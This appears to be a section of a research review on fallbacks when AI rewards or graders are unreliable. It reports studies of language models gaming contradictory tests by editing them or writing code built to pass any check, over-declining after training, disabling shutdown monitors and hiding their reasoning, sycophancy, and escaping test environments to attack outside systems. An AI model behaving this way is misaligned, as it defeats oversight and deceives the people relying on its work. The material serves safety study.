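In a later test against a non-adaptive scheduler, the reward-free rule repeated fewer steps on six of eight targets and tied on the other two. The largest drop was from 51 repeats to 18 in 60 steps. The test did not include a reward-driven scheduler, and fewer repeats did not lead to more discoveries. Still, the agent lost nothing measurable by ignoring its reward, which makes a fixed rule a good fallback for this narrow job. The rule remains vulnerable to false observations because it depends on correctly identifying which steps failed.

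### What makes a wrong reward harmless

The direction of the errors matters more than their number. If each training update moved a policy one unit in a random direction, 300 updates would typically move it about 17 units, the square root of 300, whereas 300 updates in the same direction would move it 300 units. An agent whose rewards are redrawn at random each time therefore tends to stay fairly close to its starting policy, apart from drift caused by the algorithm itself, while a consistent error moves it steadily further away. This is why the inverted reward ruined performance on the arithmetic problems and the random one did not.

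Staying close to the starting policy helps only if that policy is good. The hopper's records and Qwen's existing skills made up for the lack of information in the reward. But the half-cheetah's records mixed good and mediocre behaviour, so an agent trained on the wrong reward could learn the mediocre behaviour.

A consistent error in the reward can do more damage the longer the agent trains. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a noisy grader may only delay learning or may cause a lasting loss, depending on the training budget, how far the model is allowed to move and how much accurate reward it receives. Designers who suspect their reward is wrong could therefore train briefly and keep the policy close to one they trust.

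## Experiments that give language models a way to decline

The agents in the previous section had to act or answer however unreliable their reward was. Other researchers have let language models decline, for example by reporting a fault in the task or answering "I don't know", and measured how often the models do so and how much useful work they give up. In some of these experiments the grader is wrong, so a model can get full marks only by failing at the real task. In others the grader is right but many tasks are too hard for the model, so declining can prevent a mistake.

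### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their written descriptions. The tasks come from two public benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench (bugs to fix in real software projects). Both benchmarks grade code by running tests on it, and Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter those tests. For example, if a description asks for a function that squares a number, an altered test might require f(2) to be 5.

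The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so a model whose program passes the altered tests has almost certainly broken the instructions. A model's cheating rate is the share of these tasks that it passes, and the ideal rate is 0%. The test results are the observed reward, and the description defines the true reward. The models could see which tests had failed and submit up to ten times, but they were not trained on the results.

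In the "one-off" version of each task, a single test expects the wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, the original test remains and a new one contradicts it, for example by requiring f(2) to be 5 when the original requires 4. A model can tell from the conflicting tests alone that at least one is wrong, but it can detect a one-off error only by checking the description. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%, and the average across eight models was 38%. Cheating was less common on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

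More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models also cheated more on altered versions of easy tasks than on altered versions of hard ones. This suggests that the difficulty of the underlying work was not the only reason they cheated.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one case, two tests required the same value to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote a class that counted as equal to any string. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once wrote a function that counted its calls and returned a different answer on the second. Code like this is hard to write without noticing that the tests conflict, so recognising bad feedback was evidently not enough to make the models stop.

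Passing an altered test is strong evidence of cheating, but not proof. Zhong and colleagues removed altered SWE-bench tests that the original solution or an empty one could pass, but they couldn't check LiveCodeBench the same way because they had no standard solutions for it. A few programs also passed altered tests that the models could not see, apparently because the code allowed for unexpected cases.

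### Telling a model to stop and letting it stop

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of conflicting tasks when the instructions only asked for a correct function and forbade changes to the tests. When the instructions also told the models to stop and explain any flawed test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The stricter wording had no statistically significant effect on the original, sound tasks.

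Strict wording helped much less on SWE-bench, where it lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. One possible reason is that the models had no way to end the task. A model could point out a faulty test, but the task continued and the system kept reporting failures.

Zhong and colleagues then added a real fallback. A model could end the task immediately by submitting a short phrase asking for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, so designers cannot assume that every model will use the fallback.

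The option also reduced performance on the original tasks, because models sometimes gave up on sound ones. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss as relatively small and recommend the option. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common faulty tests are. Suppose 5 tasks in 100 have faulty tests and the model would solve the other 95 without the option. If the option prevents cheating on 45% of the faulty tasks and makes the model give up on 2% of the sound ones, it prevents about 2.3 cheats and loses 1.9 solutions. It is then worthwhile if a cheat does at least as much harm as an unfinished task.

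Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but made the models worse at sound tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing them, but the models could still cheat in other ways. Letting models submit repeatedly with feedback, rather than only once, raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

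### Accepting a stop from outside

Even if a model does not stop on its own, it may let someone else stop it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) studies how to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it has no incentive to avoid shutdown or other changes to its goal made through channels its designers chose. Hudson's rule scores each action by the value it would have if the agent could refuse shutdown without penalty, then adds a small bonus for accepting shutdown.

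Suppose a robot gets 10 if it walks straight to its target and refuses shutdown, or 8 if it takes a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Under Hudson's rule, walking straight there and accepting shutdown scores slightly more than 10, the highest score available, so the robot has no reason to take the detour.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models using tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it found an intention to cheat, shut them down before they could submit code. Their goal was either passing the tests or Hudson's version of that goal. The table gives averages across the models.

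| Behaviour | Pass the tests | Pass the tests, with a way to disable the monitor | Hudson's version of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

Hudson's version of the goal made the models accept shutdown but did not reduce cheating. This is the intended result, since the rule keeps the original goal and removes only the resistance to being stopped. Safety therefore depends on the monitor, which caught nearly all the cheating in this experiment.

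Monitors can do much worse. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, monitors built on two Claude models caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. One monitor missed a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 justified its code as a way to keep older software working, although the code did the opposite of what the task asked. Shutting an agent down from outside therefore requires an evaluator that can recognise cheating, which an agent with totally corrupt feedback may not have.

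### Impossible tasks in developers' own tests

AI companies report similar experiments in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following cheating rates on impossible tasks.

| Model and instructions | Coding problems | Tasks using a graphical interface |
|---|---|---|
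| Claude Opus 4.6, no warning | 45.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, no warning | 37.5% | 13.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, told not to cheat | 20.0% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every comparison, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems when its instructions forbade it. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the interface tasks with the same kind of instruction than without it. An instruction alone is therefore not a dependable fallback.

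OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI selected the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where it was easier to reach. The model should leave the planted flag alone, however often it fails at the real target. OpenAI built the test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face while working on difficult ExploitGym problems.

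Without production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it captured the real flag in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Sol's rate at 48%. A model can leave the planted flag alone without declining, since one that keeps attacking the real target until its time runs out also gets a perfect score.

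OpenAI says that a rate of zero on two planted services does not show that Astra will respect limits elsewhere. In another OpenAI test, a workplace program refused the model access or displayed a warning, and Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. When tasks needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, questions the planted-flag result in particular, because a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

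### Why ordinary scoring teaches guessing

A model may have a reason to guess even when its grader is always right. Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring encourages models to guess.

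A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to decline when it is unsure. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses k points and declining scores 0, the earlier threshold for acting on doubtful feedback becomes k/(1 + k). This is 50% confidence for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same trade-off by rewarding the fallback. The models receive 1 for a success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1, so falling back earns more on average whenever the chance of success is below c. Setting c to 0.8 gives the same threshold as a penalty of 4. The fallback could be an answer such as "I don't know", restoring a database to its earlier state, or passing the task to another model.

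### Why a fallback can take over during training

The right behaviour would maximise this reward, but Arora and colleagues found that ordinary training often fails to produce it. They built mazes in which an agent can try to reach a goal within 50 steps or go to a safe square that is much easier to reach. Hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error. Every maze has a short enough route to the goal, so a perfect agent would never need the safe square.

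They first used policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, the algorithm from the random-reward experiments. With another, RLOO, the outcome depended heavily on c.

| Reward for the safe square (c) | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The agent almost never falls back and makes many errors |
| 0.2 | The agent sometimes succeeds but mostly falls back, and soon stops improving |
| 0.3 or more | The agent always falls back |

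At the start of training, the agent reached the goal roughly 20% of the time, so an attempt was worth about 0.2, less than a safe square worth 0.4. With practice, its attempts could have become worth much more, but the agent learned to choose the safe square before it had improved, and then made too few attempts to get better. When the safe square was worth only 0.1, attempts were worth more from the beginning, so the agent stopped using the safe square as a fallback.

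An agent that always falls back gets almost no push to start trying again. Let p_S, p_F and p_E be its probabilities of success, fallback and error. Ordinary training maximises p_S + c × p_F. In a simple model with one adjustable number for each outcome, the push towards success is

p_S × (1 − p_S − c × p_F).

Suppose c is 0.4 and the agent succeeds 0.1% of the time, makes an error 0.1% of the time and otherwise falls back. The push is then only about 0.0006, mainly because p_S is so small.

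Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × ln p_S + c × ln(1 − p_E).

The logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number, so the agent loses a lot if success becomes extremely rare. In the same example, the push towards success is about 0.6, a thousand times as strong. The second term rewards the agent for avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by falling back.

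This objective keeps the threshold at c but is less strict below it. If an attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the agent maximises the objective by always attempting the problem when s is at least c, and attempting it with probability (1 − c)/(1 − s) when s is lower. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.1, the agent would attempt the problem 22% of the time and make an error 20% of the time. An agent that maximised the average reward would never attempt it.

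In practice, the algorithm estimates these probabilities from a limited number of attempts at each problem. If every attempt fails, the update only pushes the agent away from errors. An agent can therefore learn to decline hopeless problems more often than the formula suggests.

### What caution costs in mathematics

Arora and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 language models to respond to mathematics problems with either an answer or "I don't know". Each model learned five levels of caution, set by a sentence at the end of the problem. These instructions ranged from attempting an answer even if unsure (c = 0) to avoiding guessing (c = 0.8).

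On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the most cautious instruction cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the model answered every problem under the boldest instruction, it got 20.9% right there and 17.8% right under the most cautious one, where it declined about 73%. The share of its answers that were right therefore rose from about one-fifth to about two-thirds.

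For every 100 problems, the cautious setting avoided about 70 errors and lost about 3 successes. Caution is therefore better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the benefit from a right one. AIME is a favourable test for caution because the model could not solve most of the problems. Caution would avoid fewer errors on tasks where the model usually succeeds.

At a given error rate, GracefulRL also got more problems right than training a model to state its confidence and discarding answers below a chosen confidence level. Ordinary policy-gradient training with c = 0.4 again collapsed, and the smaller model came to decline every training problem. With GracefulRL and the same c, the smaller model solved 21% of the training problems and declined 58%.

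Adjusting the fallback reward to match the model's current success rate did not solve the problem either. The larger model's fallback rate rose to about 30%, then fell suddenly below 0.5% after about 850 training steps. So a fallback that appears to work partway through training may disappear later.

### When caution improves performance

In Minesweeper, the player reveals cells on a grid and works out where the mines are from the numbers that appear. Arora and colleagues used boards of 36 cells with six mines. The model succeeded if it revealed every safe cell within 12 turns and failed if it hit a mine or made an invalid move. If it survived all 12 turns without finishing the board, that counted as falling back, so a cautious model could waste a turn by choosing a cell that was already visible.

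| Method and fallback reward | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| MaxRL, no fallback reward | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

A moderate fallback reward reduced errors and also increased success by ten points. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe helped the model reach positions from which it could finish more easily. The model without a fallback reward made more errors late in the game, when surviving without finishing earned nothing and a risky move might still win.

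The puzzles never required guessing, so careful reasoning could always find a safe move. Caution may help less in tasks where success requires taking a risk. Each setting also seems to have had only one training run, so some of the difference in success could be due to chance.

### Questions with no good answer

A model may learn to decline hard mathematics problems without learning to decline anything else. To check this, Arora and colleagues used AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues. It mixes answerable questions with ones that omit necessary information, contain a false premise or have no known answer. The subjects include history, medicine and moral dilemmas.

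The benchmark's F1 score combines the share of a model's refusals that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions it declined. The larger mathematics model averaged 0.472 at c = 0.2 and 0.677 at c = 0.8. A standard Qwen3 model of the same size, without this training, scored 0.590. The cautious instruction therefore affected how the model responded to questions quite unlike the ones in training.

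The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a model can get a fairly high F1 score by declining every question. About 44.7% of the sampled questions were unanswerable, so a model that always declined would be right in 44.7% of its refusals and would catch every unanswerable question. Its F1 score over the whole sample would be about 0.62. The cautious model's 0.677 may be only a little better than that, though the exact comparison would differ somewhat because the published scores are averages across datasets.

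AbstentionBench can also penalise sensible caution. It marks a refusal as wrong if the question has an answer, even when the question is too hard for the model and the model was trained to decline such questions. Figures for how often the model declined answerable questions would help to distinguish good judgement from a general reluctance to answer.

### Learning to decline from a corrupt grader

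All of this training relied on a grader that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Under total corruption, the grader might instead accept half of all answers at random, so an answer would earn 0.5 on average however good it was. Training to maximise average reward would then teach the model, whatever its abilities, to answer everything if the reward for declining, c, is 0.4 and to decline everything if c is 0.6.

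The logarithmic objective leads the model to answer more often in this situation. With c = 0.6, it is highest when the model answers 80% of problems, even though the verdicts are still pure noise. A grader that accepts 95% of answers is worse, because both methods then teach the model to answer everything unless c is above 0.95. A grader that rejects every answer does less harm, because the model learns to decline.

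Designers who distrust their grader could therefore set c above the rate at which it accepts bad answers. They could estimate that rate by submitting answers they know are wrong, but this is an audit, and the estimate holds only for similar errors.

More hopefully, a model that learns to decline under a reliable grader might continue to do so under a corrupt one later. None of the experiments above demonstrates this. AbstentionBench tested whether Arora and colleagues' model could recognise a bad question, but not whether it could recognise a bad grader. OpenAI came closer by penalising cheating during Astra's training and then testing the model on an unfamiliar shortcut, but it did not measure whether Astra would report a faulty grader.

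Arora and colleagues did not study coding agents. A direct experiment would train two coding models using only sound tests, one with a fallback reward and one without, and then give both the altered tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. If the model trained with the fallback reward stopped and reported the contradiction more often, without giving up on many more sound tasks, its training would have carried over to a corrupt grader.

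## Fallbacks in deployed systems

Outside experiments, the people who run a system usually decide when to fall back. They may restore an earlier version of a model, stop training it, or program a machine to halt when it is uncertain. Companies mostly publish accounts of these decisions after something has visibly gone wrong. The accounts help explain what is lost by falling back and who notices the fault, but they cannot show how often fallbacks prevent harm, because companies seldom report fallbacks that work quietly and nobody observes what would have happened without them.

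### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

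Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal gives an accurate answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the accurate answer scores higher, by 0.75 to about 0.68. If a second change raises their share to half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. The policy that earns the most reward changes even though neither signal has become less accurate.

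Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured flattery. OpenAI launched the new version on the basis of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

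The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A model trained partly on those ratings should do well in them whether or not its answers are better. The testers' impressions were closer to an audit because the testers judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave.

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread user reports of excessive flattery, and concern among AI experts and former executives. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy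 in GPT‑4o*.

The previous version could serve as a baseline because the same public had already used it and OpenAI knew which changes separated it from the new one. Designers who restore an earlier version need to know roughly when the corruption began, and OpenAI knew this. But nobody had shown that the earlier version was free of flattery. OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and it claimed only that the restored version gave "more balanced responses". The rollback presumably also removed the update's intended improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data.

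OpenAI has since said it will block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. This makes it easier to fall back before release, when doing so only delays the launch, but OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model that was fine.

### Broken tests in SWE-bench Pro

Test suites for code are less susceptible to flattery than human ratings, but they can still be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to switch from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks with faulty grading, to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew this advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

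An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment; they found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both would have missed any faults there.

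The faults were of four types. Some tests required implementation details that the task description never mentioned. Some descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults can make a correct solution fail. The fourth type was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The pass rate of leading models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 65.9 points of that score, so the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the set. The engineers judged overly lax tests to be the main fault in only 9.4% of the set. The model must therefore have passed some tasks, at least 5% of the set, whose main fault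 can make correct solutions fail.

Some of those passes may reflect luck or sensible guesses from the surrounding code, and others may reflect copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

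OpenAI's audit examined a benchmark for finished models, but developers also train models on tasks of the same kind. Suppose that out of 100 training tasks, 70 are sound, 10 have lax tests and 20 have tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solves every task as described scores 80. A model that also works out what the 20 faulty tests will accept can score 100. The policy that maximises the corrupted reward therefore games a fifth of the tasks, even though most of the feedback is right.

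A faulty test rejects the same correct solution every time. If the same errors were spread randomly across individual verdicts, they would do much less damage, and the correction Sumyk and Kosovan used would apply.

GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, makes this worse in one respect. If a model makes eight correct attempts and the test rejects them all, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from the task. But if one of the eight instead hard-codes the value the test checks for, it scores 1 against an average of 1/8, and training makes hard-coding more likely.

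Developers who found that 30% of their tasks were broken could delete those tasks and train on the remaining 70%, but the broken tasks are hard to find. Even after software had narrowed the search, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews.

### Paused and discarded training

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted the training of their most advanced models. Only some of these interruptions had to do with rewards.

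| When (2026) | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training | The model was exploiting its rewards |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Faulty environments were appearing faster than it could fix them |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer | Mainly security and monitoring, partly the model's behaviour |
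| Announced 31 August | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Mainly containment and monitoring |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | Security |

The February case is the clearest example of a fallback from a corrupt reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers to its answers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before it learned these habits, and changed the environments before resuming training. The direct loss was three days of training. Staff could catch the problem easily because it was visible in the model's writing. It would be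 harder to tell when an exploit began if it left no such trace.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and put them back only after repairs. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

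The August pauses followed incidents in which models attacked or entered outside computer systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had named their training environments as a source of the problem. For Anthropic this is a hypothesis. To test it, the company trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

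This is stronger evidence than the earlier Anthropic experiment in one way, because the company used flawed environments from its own work instead of teaching a model about exploits. It is still weak evidence about what caused the summer's incidents, because the experiment used only flawed environments, which were a minority in ordinary training, and Anthropic says cheating in training was not the only cause. The August pause was mostly about security. Anthropic used it to build a monitor that can block a model's escape attempts, and kept some environments out of use until staff could review them by hand.

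OpenAI's reasons were less directly about the reward. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also began to require more evidence of good behaviour during training and tried to reduce "behaviors that exploit weaknesses in rewards, graders, tools, or oversight". The statement addresses unreliable feedback mainly through that last measure. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In addition to the delays, the new monitoring required extra computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of that used by the activity it monitors.

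OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI repaired its defences and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. As far as OpenAI's statements show, the pause had nothing to do with rewards, and it would not have fixed them if they had been corrupt.

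Pausing is an unusually safe baseline for training because the model does not change while training is stopped and the developers keep their checkpoints. Stopping a vehicle on a public road is not guaranteed to be safe.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next from reports by investigators Cruise hired. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

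Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the cars' software chose between pulling out of traffic and staying still, partly according to where the impact was. In this case it misclassified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Cruise later added that a map error contributed, because the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

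The car misperceived the crash, which is different from receiving a corrupt reward. The case is still relevant to fallbacks in general, because the car used doubtful information to choose its safe response. An agent with several baselines has the same problem if it chooses among them using feedback it has reason to distrust.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, one front wheel began to spin, and a cruder safeguard in the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a stop. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software never recognised that a person was under the car, but the measurement of wheel slip did not depend on its mistaken interpretation of the collision.

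Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that a brief wait for their help would have been justified. He suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly. He also points out that such a manoeuvre aims for what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", which means only a stable stop and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

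The woman was severely injured. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay still in the same circumstances. The chief executive resigned and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. The fallback caused only some of these consequences. Koopman attributes the shutdown mainly to Cruise's failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging.

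Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its recall report does not include how often pulling over had saved a stopped car from being hit by other traffic, which is also needed to judge whether the rule was bad on average.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could handle them, and some cars stood still at junctions on already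 congested streets.

Asking for help works well when requests come one at a time. Suppose a remote team that helps driverless cars can answer 20 requests a minute and normally gets 15. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next to ask will wait 15 minutes. The theorems on mentors covered earlier assume that help is available at every step, which is least likely when one fault affects many agents at once.

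In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55. It resumed service in most of the city the next day.

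The percentage makes the harm look smaller than it was. SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles at least 63 times. At least three vehicles directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. (SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area.)

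Stanford CIS noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first. It criticised treating each vehicle as independent. A designer who tested the stopping rule on one car at a time might reasonably approve it, because one car waiting at a junction is a minor nuisance. Axios, in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), pointed out that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire.

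Nobody outside Waymo can tell how many collisions the waiting prevented, and Waymo may not know either. Waymo said in its filing that without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always determine whether a car needed help to proceed. A count of the times remote staff told a car not to cross would help, though some of those cars might have crossed safely anyway. Waymo has been slow to release even simpler figures. At a public conference on 9 January, it declined to give the number of stops (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026), which it disclosed three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it would not say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

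Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. It now marks areas with a power cut so that cars there request help less often, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. Cruise had changed its software to keep cars still after a crash like the one in 2023, whereas Waymo changed its own to keep cars moving. Each change suits the accident that prompted it. Cruise's car lacked the information that a person was under it, Waymo's cars lacked the information that the district had lost power, and no single rule about stopping could have compensated for both gaps.
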